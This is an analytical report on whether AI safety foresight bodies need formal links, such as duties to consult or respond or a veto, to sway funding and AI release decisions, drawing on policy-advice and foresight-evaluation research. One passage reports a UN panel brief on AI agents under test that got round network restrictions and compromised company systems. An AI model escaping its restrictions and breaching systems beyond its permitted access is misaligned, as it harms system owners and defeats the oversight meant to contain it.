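# Whether AI safety foresight bodies need formal links to funding and release decisions to influence outcomes

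## Foresight bodies and the decisions they try to change

AI safety foresight bodies study how artificial intelligence may develop, warn of the harm it could do, and advise the people who fund safety research or decide whether to release new AI models. Some belong to governments, some are independent institutes, and a few are teams inside the companies that build the models. Most can only advise, so a minister, foundation or chief executive who receives a forecast or warning need not act on it. This report asks whether such bodies change decisions only when they have a formal link to those decisions, meaning a written rule that gives their advice a fixed place in the process or a fixed effect on the outcome. The rule might require the decision-maker to respond to the advice, set money aside for acting on it, or let the body veto a release.

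Such rules would be unnecessary if good forecasts changed decisions by themselves, but there are reasons to doubt that they do. *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us*, an essay by someone whom decision-makers pay to think about the future, notes that forecasters have known for decades how to make well-calibrated predictions (events they rate at 70 per cent do happen about 70 per cent of the time), yet most governments and large firms have not adopted the method. Downing Street, the British prime minister's office, set up a forecasting operation and then disbanded it. The essay lists the usual explanations, which are that a public record of hits and misses threatens powerful people, that a good average means little to someone facing a single high-stakes choice, and that forecasts estimate whether Y will happen when the person in charge wants to know whether to do X.

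That last mismatch may matter most. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give the example of an official who learns that an event has a 20 per cent chance but still doesn't know whether any particular action would raise or lower it. They want forecasters to answer conditional questions instead, such as how the odds would change under different investment plans. They add that planning informed by forecasts rarely develops on its own and probably needs direction from senior levels. This tentatively supports formal links, though the claim is based on experience rather than measured results.

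Leicht's *Powerless Predictions* makes the complaint about AI. Writing in 2025, a month after the release of AI 2027 (a detailed scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years), he argued that the AI safety community predicts AI progress fairly well but doesn't use those predictions when it makes policy. He says its advocates failed to foresee that economic interests would increasingly oppose them, that close ties to one political party would hurt them when that party lost power, and that legal rules based on the amount of computing power used in training would become outdated. He attributes these failures to a shortage of people who turn predictions into political strategy. If he is right, a duty to respond would not fill that gap. His evidence, however, is his own retrospective reading of a few lost campaigns.

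Ignoring a forecast can also be sensible. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved thirteen years closer, to 2047, between rounds a year apart. The same survey put the full automation of labour at 2116. A foundation that rebuilt its budget around each new median would keep abandoning programmes before they were finished. Nobody can yet check who is good at predicting when artificial general intelligence (broadly, AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people) will arrive, because it hasn't arrived.

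### Foresight, forecasts and evaluations

Foresight is organised work on possible futures, meant to inform present decisions. It uses forecasts, scenarios, expert surveys and searches for early signs of change. *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight*, from the Government Office for Science, teaches British civil servants two of the standard tools. Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of threats and opportunities. Scenarios describe plausible future worlds. A common way to build them is to pick two large uncertainties and use them as the axes of a grid, which gives four scenarios in which to test a policy.

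A forecast is narrower, a stated probability or date for a defined event, so that people can later score it as right or wrong. "AI will transform the economy" is not a forecast, and neither is calling an event "a distinct possibility". The psychologist Philip Tetlock complains in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026) that the latter phrase can mean anything from a 20 to an 80 per cent chance. He says experts with high status have little reason to be more exact, because they can be proved wrong if they give a number.

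Scenario writers and forecasters have long been wary of each other. In *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) explain that scenario planners think there are too many possible futures to assign probabilities to, so plausibility has to suffice, while forecasters think useful probabilities are possible. Some writers therefore use "foresight" only for scenario work. The wider sense, which includes forecasting, suits AI safety better because many of its practitioners do both. AI 2027, for example, based a story on a quantitative forecast.

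Evaluators, unlike forecasters, test existing AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. A forecaster might estimate the chance that by 2028 some model will be able to break into a bank's network without human help, while an evaluator would give a current model a practice network and watch what it does. The evaluator gets a result within a week, but the forecaster may have to wait years to learn whether the estimate was any good. The advantage of forecasting is that it can cover models nobody has built yet, while there is still time to prepare for them.

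In practice, evaluation and forecasting overlap. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon": how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Sarma and colleagues, METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours in December 2025. Newer models have since gone well past that. Each such figure is an evaluation, and extending a trend line through a few years of them produces a forecast.

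A company that tests its model before release may also miss what outsiders will later get out of it with better tools, more money or more time, and it can only predict the size of that shortfall. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) makes this point and concludes that such predictions matter more as tests become less able to find the upper limit of a model's abilities. It adds that companies cannot yet easily base safety decisions on forecasts, although Anthropic and Google DeepMind are both putting money into better methods.

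### The main kinds of body

Strictly defined, a foresight body is an organisation, unit or panel whose main product is foresight. AI safety has some of these and several similar groups. This section covers them together because they all advise the same decision-makers.

One independent forecasting institute, the Forecasting Research Institute, repeatedly surveys a standing panel of experts about AI and compares the forecasts of AI models with those of "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of accuracy. Its director of research, Ezra Karger, told the Harvard panel that researchers tend to start from the academic literature when they should start from what policymakers want to know.

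Epoch AI measures AI progress by tracking quantities such as the computing power developers use to train new models. In 2024 it estimated that this computing power was growing by a factor of four to five each year. Such a group can influence a decision without making predictions, because others will extrapolate from its trends. Its data is also more reliable than most foresight material, since Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power as a robust signal and specific dates for advanced AI as a weak one.

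Britain founded the first government institute for testing AI models in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is primarily an evaluator, and it tests some companies' models before release. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), the companies grant that access at their own discretion and may withdraw it, and the institute cannot demand changes to a model or block a release. Its place in government probably still gives it some influence. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) suggests that official status helped such institutes negotiate access, since a company that refused might face compulsion later. If so, the institute has benefited from the possibility of a formal power that did not yet exist.

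The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, established by the UN General Assembly, is the newest of the international expert panels. On 21 September 2026 it published its first thematic brief, on an incident in which AI agents under test at OpenAI got round network restrictions and compromised systems belonging to OpenAI and another company, Hugging Face. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports the brief's central warning that, although people managed to stop this incident, this gives no assurance that they could keep control of more capable systems. This is foresight because the panel is judging future models from the behaviour of present ones.

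Some foresight teams work inside AI companies. Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, for example, looks for ways the company's methods of keeping its models to their intended behaviour might fail. Its leader, Evan Hubinger, has put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than ten per cent, and has said that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning AI far beyond human ability. The team is closer to the people who decide on releases than any outside institute is, but it is unclear whether this gives it any influence over them.

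These AI bodies are all young. Governments have had general foresight units for much longer, and those units report to different institutions. The OECD describes Finland's Sitra as reporting directly to Parliament and France Stratégie as reporting to the prime minister. The longer record of general units is useful evidence on whether foresight bodies need formal links to decisions to influence outcomes, which AI bodies alone cannot yet settle.

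### Funding and release

Foresight bodies try to influence two kinds of decision, and different people make each kind. The first is funding. Governments pay for safety research through their science and defence agencies, and philanthropic foundations make grants. Companies also make funding decisions when they choose how many researchers and how much computing power to assign to safety instead of to making models more capable, though outsiders see no application or award.

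Believing a forecast does not settle such a choice. Sarma and colleagues point out that a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast may still act differently, because they weigh security against innovation differently. Earlier commitments also narrow the options, as when advice to slow down reaches an executive who has already signed contracts to move fast. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them running for years.

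A release decision is a choice to deploy a model inside a company, offer it to customers, publish its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone can then copy and run), delay its release, or withdraw it. Company executives usually make the decision, under a board that may or may not intervene, and the state sometimes has a say. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that a release is the last of perhaps hundreds of decisions, and that earlier ones, such as which tests to run or which incidents to class as minor, may have made it inevitable. A foresight body that gives advice only at the end may therefore have little left to influence. Timing matters even more when weights are published, because nobody can recall the copies.

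Many companies now organise the release decision around capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which a company's or regulator's rules require stronger safeguards. For example, a company might require tighter security and stricter limits on use for any model able to give a beginner serious help in making a dangerous pathogen. It tests each new model for that ability, and if a model reaches the threshold, the safeguards have to be in place before the company proceeds. The reasoning, according to Sarma and colleagues, is that such a model is a worry as soon as it exists, not only once it goes on sale.

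Evaluators' work is more visible, but foresight is needed to guess which abilities will turn out to be dangerous and to estimate how soon a model will reach them, since a company cannot build strong security in the week after a bad test result. People dispute what a milestone means even as a model passes it, and Sarma and colleagues are wary of treating thresholds as trip wires that set off a fixed response. They note that AI systems have already passed professional examinations and outgrown tests meant to last for years, and that no single one of these milestones changed policy dramatically.

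### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

Arguments about formal links often run three claims together. One is that a link is necessary: without it, advice has no influence. Another is that a link is sufficient: with it, advice will have influence. The third is only that a link helps. Write L for the presence of a formal link and I for a decision that the advice changed. Then the claims are:

- necessary: P(I | no L) = 0
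- sufficient: P(I | L) = 1
- helpful: P(I | L) > P(I | no L), other things being equal

One clear case of unlinked advice changing a decision would disprove the claim that formal links are necessary, and one clear case of linked advice changing nothing would disprove the claim that they are sufficient. No single case can disprove the claim that links make influence more likely, because that claim is about how often advice changes decisions across many cases.

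Moore's Law is evidence against the literal claim that foresight needs formal links to decisions in order to influence them. It began as Gordon Moore's observation about the pace of progress in computer chips, and Sarma and colleagues recount how it became a shared plan for an industry. Firms, investors and governments organised their spending around it, and Moore himself thought it had become more or less self-fulfilling. Chipmakers kept to the curve because they feared falling behind. A defender of formal links can answer that following Moore's Law meant doing what competition was already pushing companies to do, whereas heeding a safety warning often means going slower than rivals. The claim that formal links are necessary is therefore stronger if it is limited to unwelcome advice.

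Rosenbacke and colleagues stress that outside evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything. This point is about control, which they define as more than the ability to warn or recommend. It doesn't support the broad version of the claim, because a body can lack control and still have influence. Their paper allows for this, since they think the most informative number about a company is how many decisions changed after a challenge, before anyone had to use a power to stop.

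Formal links are not sufficient either, as the same paper explains. A company could keep a formal record of every objection to a release but write the objections down only after the decision, so that the advice had no effect on it. The OECD's *Supporting decision making with strategic foresight* lists a clear mandate as only one of the things that keep foresight in use within governments. Governments also need skilled people, a place for foresight in ordinary policymaking, a way to learn from results, and senior officials who want the work.

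The remaining, modest claim is the most plausible and the hardest to test. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* argues that charitable funders close to the field have spent nearly 100 million dollars on forecasting without demonstrably improving decisions. Even if that is true, it doesn't tell us whether formal links would have helped, because advice can fail for other reasons. The Swift Centre, a British forecasting group, has been trying a different remedy. *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* describes its competition to turn its AI forecasts into short briefs for an official with fifteen minutes to read and two days to make a recommendation. Better briefs and formal links might each improve the odds of influencing a decision, but if a body gains both at once, we can't tell which one made the difference. The officials and executives most willing to bind themselves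 to outside advice are also probably those who were already inclined to take it, so linked bodies could look more influential than unlinked ones even if the link added nothing.

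## What counts as influence and how it is measured

Comparing bodies with and without formal links requires a way to tell when advice has changed a decision. Advice influences a decision if the decision would have been different without it. If a minister was going to fund a laboratory anyway, a report recommending that funding had no influence on the choice, even if the minister thanks the people who wrote it.

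Influence may be a change in what someone decides, how much they spend or when they act. *The impact and value of the Foresight research programme* (Dunleavy, Bastow and Tinkler, 2008) reviewed eight projects from Foresight, the British government's long-range research programme, including one on flood risk up to a century ahead. It quotes an official who said that without Foresight's support the government's later work on flooding would have been less comprehensive, but that "we would have eventually got round to it". On that account, the study improved the work and brought it forward.

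People often measure citation, agreement or attention instead of influence, which is harder to observe. British local authorities cited the flood study on their websites, but Dunleavy and colleagues thought the authorities had done little more with it than post it there. Research can also matter without anyone citing it. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Studying the Use of Research Evidence in Policy and Practice* (2015) gives the example of a school district that adopts a curriculum without knowing about the research behind it. Agreement doesn't show influence if the decision-maker already held the same view. Attention may fade, as it did for a Foresight report on transport that a local official remembered as "a bit of a five minute wonder".

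### An invented example

Suppose one body can veto the release of AI models. Companies bring it 20 releases in a year and it blocks none, but the companies delay 3 for fear of a veto. Another body can only advise. It makes 20 recommendations and decision-makers adopt 12, but they would have done 11 of those things anyway.

| | Body with a veto | Advisory body |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 20 releases | 20 recommendations |
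| Visible results | 0 blocked | 12 adopted |
| Decisions changed | 3 delayed | 12 − 11 = 1 |

The advisory body appears more influential if we count visible results (12 to 0), but the body with the veto appears more influential if we count changed decisions (3 to 1).

These numbers can't show that real vetoes work better than real advice, but they do show how little a public record reveals about influence. Even if the eight rejected recommendations had no effect, the 12 adopted ones could have changed anywhere from zero to 12 decisions. If only 8 of those 12 decisions would have happened anyway, the advisory body would have changed 4, more than the veto body, with the same public record. The veto body's record is just as ambiguous, because a body that never blocks anything might be feared or might be a rubber stamp. The count also treats all decisions as equal, although one recommendation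 that doubled a safety budget could matter more than three short delays.

### How decision-makers use research

Most of the vocabulary for this subject comes from Carol Weiss, who studied what American officials did with social research. The William T. Grant Foundation bases its definitions on her work and that of Sandra Nutley and Huw Davies. In instrumental use, someone applies a finding directly to a decision. In conceptual use, research changes how people think about a problem. In symbolic use, also called tactical or political use, someone cites research to justify a position.

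A foundation that reads a forecast and moves a grant round forward by a year is using it instrumentally. An official who reads AI scenarios for several years and comes to see AI as a security problem as well as an industrial opportunity is using them conceptually. A company that quotes a reassuring forecast to defend a release it has already scheduled is using it symbolically.

Weiss thought that instrumental use was rare. According to AcaWiki's summary of her 1979 paper *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, she called the hope that commissioned studies would settle decisions "wildly optimistic". That would require a well-defined decision that depended on information, people with the authority to make it, and clear findings that reached them at the right moment and did not offend strong political interests. When a study did have a direct effect, it was usually on a minor decision.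 Conaway, who has worked throughout her career to bring research and policy closer together, also thinks conceptual use is probably far more common than instrumental use. Conceptual use is hard to measure, because a gradual change in how officials see a problem has no date and may leave no document behind. Weiss also warned that bad generalisations can spread in this way along with good ones.

Symbolic use often has no influence, but research that one official cites to support a position they already hold may change another official's decision. In the flood case, a government official told Dunleavy and colleagues that anyone who asked the Treasury for more money without research to back the request "may as well forget it". The study might have helped officials who already wanted more flood defences to win the money, without changing their own views.

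The William T. Grant Foundation adds a category called imposed use, in which a mandate requires people to use research. This is similar to what a formal link does, and it can mislead evaluators. A ministry with a duty to respond to a body's advice will mention that advice in its documents whether or not it changes its plans. Linked bodies will therefore tend to be cited more often than unlinked ones, even where they have no more influence.

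### What foresight is meant to do

Weiss's categories describe what decision-makers do with research. *The impact of foresight on innovation policy-making* (Havas, Schartinger and Weber, 2010) instead describes three functions of foresight itself. Informing means producing findings about trends, challenges and options and passing them to policymakers. Advising means interpreting those findings in light of a particular ministry's or agency's position and turning them into policy proposals. Facilitating means bringing people together so that they learn from one another, form a shared view of the future and find it easier to act on policies afterwards.

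For each function they list effects by how long they take to appear. In shortened form, the list runs as follows.

| Function | Immediate effects | Intermediate effects | Ultimate effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing | More recognition of the topic; individual learning; better understanding of others' views; wider foresight skills; new contacts | A shared understanding that lasts | Capable newcomers join the people shaping the field |
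| Advising | Hidden agendas come into the open; effective action | Recommendations and options; faster learning and unlearning of policies; discovery of obstacles to more open government | Changed public and private agendas; new policies; forward-looking steps in organisations' procedures |
| Facilitating | Collective learning; shared long-term visions; awareness that changes are connected | Networks for action; follow-up activities; new projects | Changes to research and teaching; more coherent policies; a culture of longer-term thinking |

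Only a few of these effects are changed decisions. "Effective action" and "new policies" clearly qualify, and changed agendas might. Most of the others could lead to a changed decision but need not. For example, a foresight body could teach its participants a great deal and introduce them to useful people without changing any budget or release date.

People still benefit from taking part. Alkin and King, in *The Historical Development of Evaluation Use*, explain that evaluators eventually added "process use" to instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use, to cover what people gain from participating in an evaluation. The equivalent in foresight is the facilitating function. Havas and colleagues admit, however, that there was little hard evidence even for the informing function, and that researchers had not yet studied the other two functions closely.

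### Why influence is hard to trace

Foresight often takes years to affect policy. Havas and colleagues found only four usable evaluations of recent national programmes. None came more than three years after the programme ended, and the British one took place while the programme was still running. In Hungary, some of the effects on government strategy appeared only after the evaluators had finished. Dunleavy and colleagues reviewed the flood study four years after its launch, but one senior official told them that real influence by 2015 would be a good result, since large plans come up for review only about every six years.

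Waiting longer doesn't solve the problem, because other causes accumulate. By 2008, Britain had experienced the 2007 floods and its officials had read the Stern report on climate change. Anyone looking for the effect of a 2004 study on later flood policy would have to separate it from the effects of both. The School of International Futures' *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021), which drew on case studies of eight countries, likewise reports that policymakers valued foresight, but that it was much harder to show that a particular piece of work had caused a particular policy change.

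Confidential advice is even harder to trace. Havas and colleagues note that effects on private companies don't show up in public documents, so evaluators are left with anecdotes from participants. Evaluations can be secret too. One evaluation of the German government's foresight programme was never published, and the review by Dunleavy and colleagues was confidential at first. Published text can also mislead. One person Dunleavy and colleagues interviewed said the flood study had presented its spending implications in a deliberately confusing way to avoid alarming the Treasury, and thought the two sides had an unspoken agreement to do so. Outsiders can't confirm or refute a claim of private influence, and the same problem arises with some AI forecasters.

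The worst problem may be that the experts who write foresight studies often also advise the ministry. Foresight published a study of obesity in October 2007, and the government published an obesity strategy three months later. Lead researchers from the study also chaired and guided the panels that oversaw the writing of the strategy. If the two documents agree, the study may have persuaded the government, or the experts may have given the same advice they would have given without it. Dunleavy and colleagues suspected something similar in a project on addiction and drugs, and called it "impact by association".

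Havas and colleagues quote an American government office's judgment that some or all of British Foresight's successes might have happened anyway, in part or later. They reply that a vision many people have worked out together differs from an idea held by a few individuals, because those people will feel they own it and be readier to carry it out. This is a reasonable account of how a study could matter without containing new ideas, but it still needs evidence that someone acted differently as a result.

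### What the evaluators' tools miss

The review by Dunleavy and colleagues at the London School of Economics is a useful test of the available methods because it used many of them. They interviewed about fifty people, ran web surveys, searched the press, and counted and classified references to each project on government, university and other websites. The Foresight programme commissioned the review, and outsiders can't fully check it because the public version omits the list of interviewees and the detailed account of methods.

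**Interviews** are the only one of these tools that lets reviewers ask people directly what would have happened otherwise, but they also produce claims that nobody can confirm. One researcher said the Department for Transport had built Foresight's scenarios into its business planning, but the reviewers could find no one at the department to confirm it. Interviewees may also disagree about the same events. One academic called the obesity study a strong blueprint for the government's strategy, while another wasn't sure how much of the study the strategy had used.

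Even a careful answer that sounds precise may not measure influence. A policy official said the flood study was "30 to 40 per cent significant" in the government's flood strategy. But a study could supply a third of the evidence and change nothing if the other two-thirds would have led to the same decision, and a much smaller contribution could change the outcome of a close decision.

**Surveys** reach more people and produce scores that evaluators can compare, but many respondents are guessing. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents rated Foresight's impact on central government at an average of 5.2 and its impact on charities and other voluntary groups at 3.3, but 57 per cent said they were not sure about the voluntary groups. Most respondents were academic scientists, who may have had little contact with such groups.

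**Citation counts** don't depend on anyone's memory or goodwill, but they conflicted with the survey ratings. Voluntary groups came last in the ratings for the flood study, yet were among those that cited it most online. Dunleavy and colleagues acknowledged the inconsistency. Charities may simply be better at posting documents on their websites. A high count also doesn't necessarily show influence. The addiction project ranked third for the number of government departments that cited it, but the interviews revealed no major or specific effect on policy.

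**Tracing text** means looking for a study's words and proposals in later policy documents. Havas and colleagues report that Hungarian government papers sometimes reproduced exact passages from the country's foresight programme. This is good evidence that somebody read the work, but officials may copy a convenient paragraph to support a policy they have already chosen. The government may also be the original source of the matching text. The flood study used data and methods from the environment ministry, so a match between the study and the ministry's later strategy might come from the ministry's own material.

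Combining the tools helps, since several officials independently named the scale of investment needed as something the government had taken from the flood study. But a write-up can still present a contribution as the cause. In one list of impacts, Dunleavy and colleagues write that the study "led to" higher Treasury funding for flood defence. In their summary, they write that it "partially influenced" the decision, and in their detailed case study, they report that no interviewee thought the study alone was responsible. They also give the sum as £800 million a year in the list and the summary, but as £800 million over three years in the case study.

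Evaluators could measure influence more accurately if decision-makers recorded their intentions before reading the advice. Malta took a step in this direction by setting criteria for success in advance, including changes to the text of its National Development Plan. But the plan might have included the same text without the advice, so a record of the original intentions would be better. Even that would miss the three delayed releases in the invented example, because the companies would already have allowed for the veto when recording their plans.

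## What a formal link is and why one might be needed

A foresight body has a formal link to a funding or release decision when a written rule connects the two. The rule may be a law, a foundation's bylaws or a company policy, but it must apply to the decision-maker even when the body's advice is unwelcome.

This excludes many things that people loosely call links. A forecaster who has lunch with the minister every week may well have influence, but the minister would break no rule by cancelling the lunches. Customs don't count either. In 1996 a British MP asked government departments which advisory bodies they had to consult and which they had to answer. The minister David Willetts replied that his department responded publicly to some bodies, including the government's panel on sustainable development, although no statute required it to (Hansard, *HC Deb 21 March 1996 vol 274 c295W*). The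 panel had no formal link, because a later minister could have stopped responding without breaking any law.

### Degrees of link

Some links are much more binding than others. The table lists the main arrangements roughly from least to most binding. In each invented example, a body expects AI models to become able to help a beginner make a dangerous pathogen.

| Arrangement | What the decision-maker must do | Example |
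|---|---|---|
| Publication only | Nothing | An institute posts its forecast on its website |
| Commission | Nothing with the advice, once it arrives | A minister asks the institute for a forecast |
| Reporting line or seat at the table | Receive the advice or admit the adviser | The head of a company's forecasting team attends the meetings that decide on releases |
| Duty to consult | Ask for the advice and consider it before deciding | Executives must obtain the team's view before each release |
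| Duty to respond | Answer the advice and give reasons for rejecting it | A foundation must explain in writing why it won't fund the research its panel recommends |
| Earmarked money or automatic trigger | Spend or act as the rule lays down | A ministry must release £5 million for vaccine research once its panel puts the risk above 30 per cent |
| Veto | Stop, if the body objects | A safety board blocks the release |

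Everything in the table from the duty to consult downwards counts as a formal link. A reporting line or a seat counts only if a written rule guarantees it for the decision in question, and even then the link is weak because the decision-makers don't have to listen. Publication and commission do not count.

Earmarked money here means money set aside for acting on a foresight body's advice. It doesn't include a guaranteed budget for the body itself, which pays the advisers but doesn't oblige anyone to use their work.

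A single body can have several of these arrangements at once. Britain's *Climate Change Act 2008* is a useful example because it sets them out publicly. The Act created an expert committee, now called the Climate Change Committee, to advise ministers on carbon budgets, which are five-year caps on the country's emissions. The Committee doesn't work on AI, but it advises the government on how to respond to harm that is decades away.

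Under the *Climate Change Act 2008*, a minister may ask the Committee for advice or analysis on anything to do with climate change, and the Committee must supply it. The minister may ignore the reply to such a commission. For carbon budgets, however, the Committee must send its advice at least six months before the last date for setting a budget, and the minister must take that advice into account before putting a draft before Parliament. If the draft sets a different level from the one the Committee recommended, the minister must publish the reasons. The Committee also reports to Parliament on progress each year, usually by the end of June, and the government must answer the points it raises by 15 October. The Committee has no veto, and its advice doesn't release any money.

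A duty to consult can also exist on its own. On the same day as Willetts's reply, an environment minister listed several committees that ministers had to consult by law, including the Advisory Committee on Hazardous Substances (Hansard, *HC Deb 21 March 1996 vol 274 cc273-4W*, 1996).

The order in the table is only rough. A duty to respond with no deadline may constrain decision-makers less in practice than a seat at a meeting where they have to face the adviser in person. Even a deadline can be moved. The minister who owes the Committee an answer by 15 October may extend the date by an order that takes effect unless Parliament objects. The tighter links also suit different decisions. A veto can stop a model's release and earmarked money can make a foundation pay for neglected research, but neither can do both.

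### Location and bindingness

How close advisers work to power does not settle whether they have a formal link to decisions. Political scientists long treated closeness as a source of influence. Their older models of "policy advisory systems", meaning all the sources from which a government takes advice, assumed that advisers inside government had more influence than those outside.

In 1995, John Halligan added a second dimension, how much the government controls the adviser. *The dual dynamics of policy advisory systems* (Craft and Howlett, 2013) reproduces his grid. Inside government, a minister's private office is under high control and a statutory authority is under low control. Outside government, a consultant on contract is under high control and a trade union is under low control.

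Halligan's second dimension is easy to confuse with bindingness, but it runs the other way. It measures how far the government can direct the adviser, whereas bindingness measures how far the advice constrains the government. A minister can tell a consultant exactly what to study and then ignore the report. If "inside" means inside the organisation that makes the decision, location and bindingness can combine in all four ways:

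| | No rule binds the decision-maker | A rule binds the decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| Inside | A strategy unit that sends the minister memos | A company risk committee that must approve each release |
| Outside | An institute that publishes AI forecasts | The Climate Change Committee, which ministers must consult and answer |

(Halligan would probably have put the Climate Change Committee with the statutory authorities, inside government. It is outside the department that sets carbon budgets, which is what matters here.)

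The OECD's *Building Anticipatory Capacity with Strategic Foresight in Government* describes a study of German ministries by Priebe, Veit and Warnke, who found that creating foresight units and giving them resources "does not necessarily lead to proactive and forward-looking policymaking". They call the gap between foresight work and policy "loose coupling". Germany had the units, but no binding rules required every ministry to use foresight systematically. This fits the case for formal links, but the researchers also thought foresight needed shared expectations among civil servants and a working culture in which people took it seriously, and Germany was short of both.

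The European Union's scientific panel on AI is a mixed case. Its 60 independent experts, most of them from universities, advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the most general AI models. In October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people lost control of models and on AI systems that improve themselves, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the Commission appoints the experts, provides their secretariat, and pays them fees only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. A request for information from a company needs the support of a third of the panel, and the AI Office may still refuse it.

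All of that is control over the advisers. But the members can also decide for themselves to prepare a "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office about a model, and issue it if a majority of the panel agrees. This gives them at least a weak formal link to the regulator, because their warnings are guaranteed to reach it even when it didn't ask for them. They have this link even though they work outside the Commission and depend on it for their appointments.

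A rival explanation attributes influence to the content of advice rather than to location or rules. Craft and Howlett (2012) argue in *Policy formulation, governance shifts and policy influence* that content matters more than where the adviser sits. In a later article, they add that advice has influence when its type suits the issue. They use Scott Prasser's distinction between "hot" advice, which is short-term, partisan and about winning, and "cold" advice, which is long-term, independent and based on research. Foresight is among the coldest kinds of advice. Craft and Howlett list both insiders (statistical agencies and senior departmental advisers) and outsiders (think tanks and academics) as sources of cold advice.

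If they are right, a foresight body might gain more by tying its work to a decision that a minister faces this month than by winning a duty to respond. But their argument is about how to classify advice, and the 2012 article ends with hypotheses for others to test. *Studying Policy Advice 'Systems'* describes core, secondary and peripheral advisers whose positions vary between sectors and over time, so the same institute might be central to a debate about AI and biology but marginal to one about AI and jobs.

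### Three hard cases

A simple test settles most doubtful cases: could the decision-maker skip the advice without breaking a written rule?

A minister who requests advice from an outside body may be more likely to act on it than on an unsolicited report. But the request alone does not create a formal link, because the minister can ignore the advice without breaking a rule. There is a formal link if the terms of the request promise a published reply within a set period, such as sixty days. That promise is a written rule that obliges the minister to respond, though the duty is weak because the minister wrote the rule and can withdraw it.

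An inside team can have a formal link even if the chief executive may overrule it. Such teams are harder to classify because people often assume that advice someone can overrule must be unlinked, but duties to consult and to respond both leave the final choice with the decision-maker. If policy says the company can't release a model until the team has reported and the chief executive has answered, the team has a link, even if the chief executive rejects its advice every time. A team whose opinion the chief executive merely tends to ask for has no link, however closely they work together.

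The hardest case is a veto held by people the company can replace. Suppose a company's charter lets a safety board block any release, but also lets the directors dismiss the board's members at will. This is formally the tightest link in the table, but the directors can respond to a veto by appointing a friendlier board and asking again. The veto's strength therefore depends on how slow and public that would be. The directors may prefer to drop the release if replacing the board would take six months and make the front pages, but if they can do it in an afternoon without anyone outside hearing of it, the board has little more than a right to be consulted.

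It therefore makes sense to read the rules on appointment, dismissal and money alongside the rule that creates the link. Under the EU regulation, the Commission may dismiss an expert who is no longer independent of AI companies or who breaks confidentiality, but not one who merely disagrees with it. The experts' terms last only two years, though, so an expert who wants another may hesitate to displease the people who grant it. British ministers may direct how the Climate Change Committee does its work but not the content of its advice. They also decide the size and conditions of its grants.

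The people bound by a rule may also be able to change it. Executives can often rewrite a company policy that binds them, but a minister who wants to escape the *Climate Change Act 2008* has to persuade Parliament.

### The argument for formal links

The case for giving foresight bodies formal links rests on four premises:

1. Decision-makers have reasons to discount unwelcome warnings.
2. Without a formal link, ignoring a warning costs them little.
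3. A link raises that cost, or brings the advice in before the decision.
4. The link does not damage the advice by more than it increases its use.

If all four hold, linked bodies will do more good than unlinked ones that give similar advice. This doesn't show that links are necessary. They would be necessary only if the consequences of ignoring unlinked advice were never enough to change a decision, and the argument assumes only that those consequences are small.

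A small calculation shows how the first three premises fit together. Let *c* be what it costs the decision-maker to heed a warning, and *b* the benefit the decision-maker expects from heeding it. Let *k* be the cost of ignoring it when there is no link, and *r* the extra cost that a link adds. A decision-maker who weighs only these things will heed the warning in the following cases:

- without a link: b + k > c
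- with a link: b + k + r > c

The link changes the decision only if *c* falls between the two totals.

Suppose a three-month delay would cost a company £10 million. The company expects the delay to save it £4 million by preventing accidents that would hurt its own business, and it expects to lose £3 million through resignations and bad press if it ignores the warning. Delaying would therefore save it £7 million, which is less than the delay would cost, so it releases the model. If a rule made it publish its reasons, and the embarrassment cost it another £2 million, the total would rise to £9 million and it would still release. It would wait if a rule added £5 million instead, because the total would then be £12 million.

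The company would have waited even without any formal link if resignations and bad press had threatened to cost £7 million instead of £3 million (4 + 7 = 11). It would also have waited if the warning had come before it signed contracts with customers, when a delay would have cost only £6 million. This calculation doesn't apply to a veto, which takes the choice away from the company instead of making one option more expensive.

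People often discount a warning that might be right because the burden of heeding it falls on them now, while the harm would come later and fall mostly on others. An executive who delays a release loses revenue this quarter, and if the delay prevents a disaster, nobody will see that it did. The OECD names short-termism and risk aversion among the most apparent obstacles to foresight in government. Risk aversion can be an obstacle because officials may see spending money on a problem that hasn't appeared yet as the riskier course.

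The best objection to formal links is that decision-makers are often right to discount warnings. Warnings are easy to issue, many are false alarms, and a funder who acted on all of them would waste a lot of money. Companies also have their own reasons to avoid a catastrophe. This is all true, but the argument for formal links assumes only that decision-makers also have some bad reasons for discounting warnings. A duty to respond handles this fairly well, because decision-makers can still reject a forecast they think is poor if they explain what is wrong with it. Vetoes and automatic triggers don't allow that, so the objection is stronger against them.

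British law gives some support to the claim that ignoring unlinked advice has few consequences. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that public bodies in Britain have no general duty to consult just because a decision is important. They must consult only if legislation requires it or if people have a "legitimate expectation" of it, which can arise from a promise or a settled practice. A court would therefore usually have no grounds to review a minister's failure to read an institute's report on AI risk.

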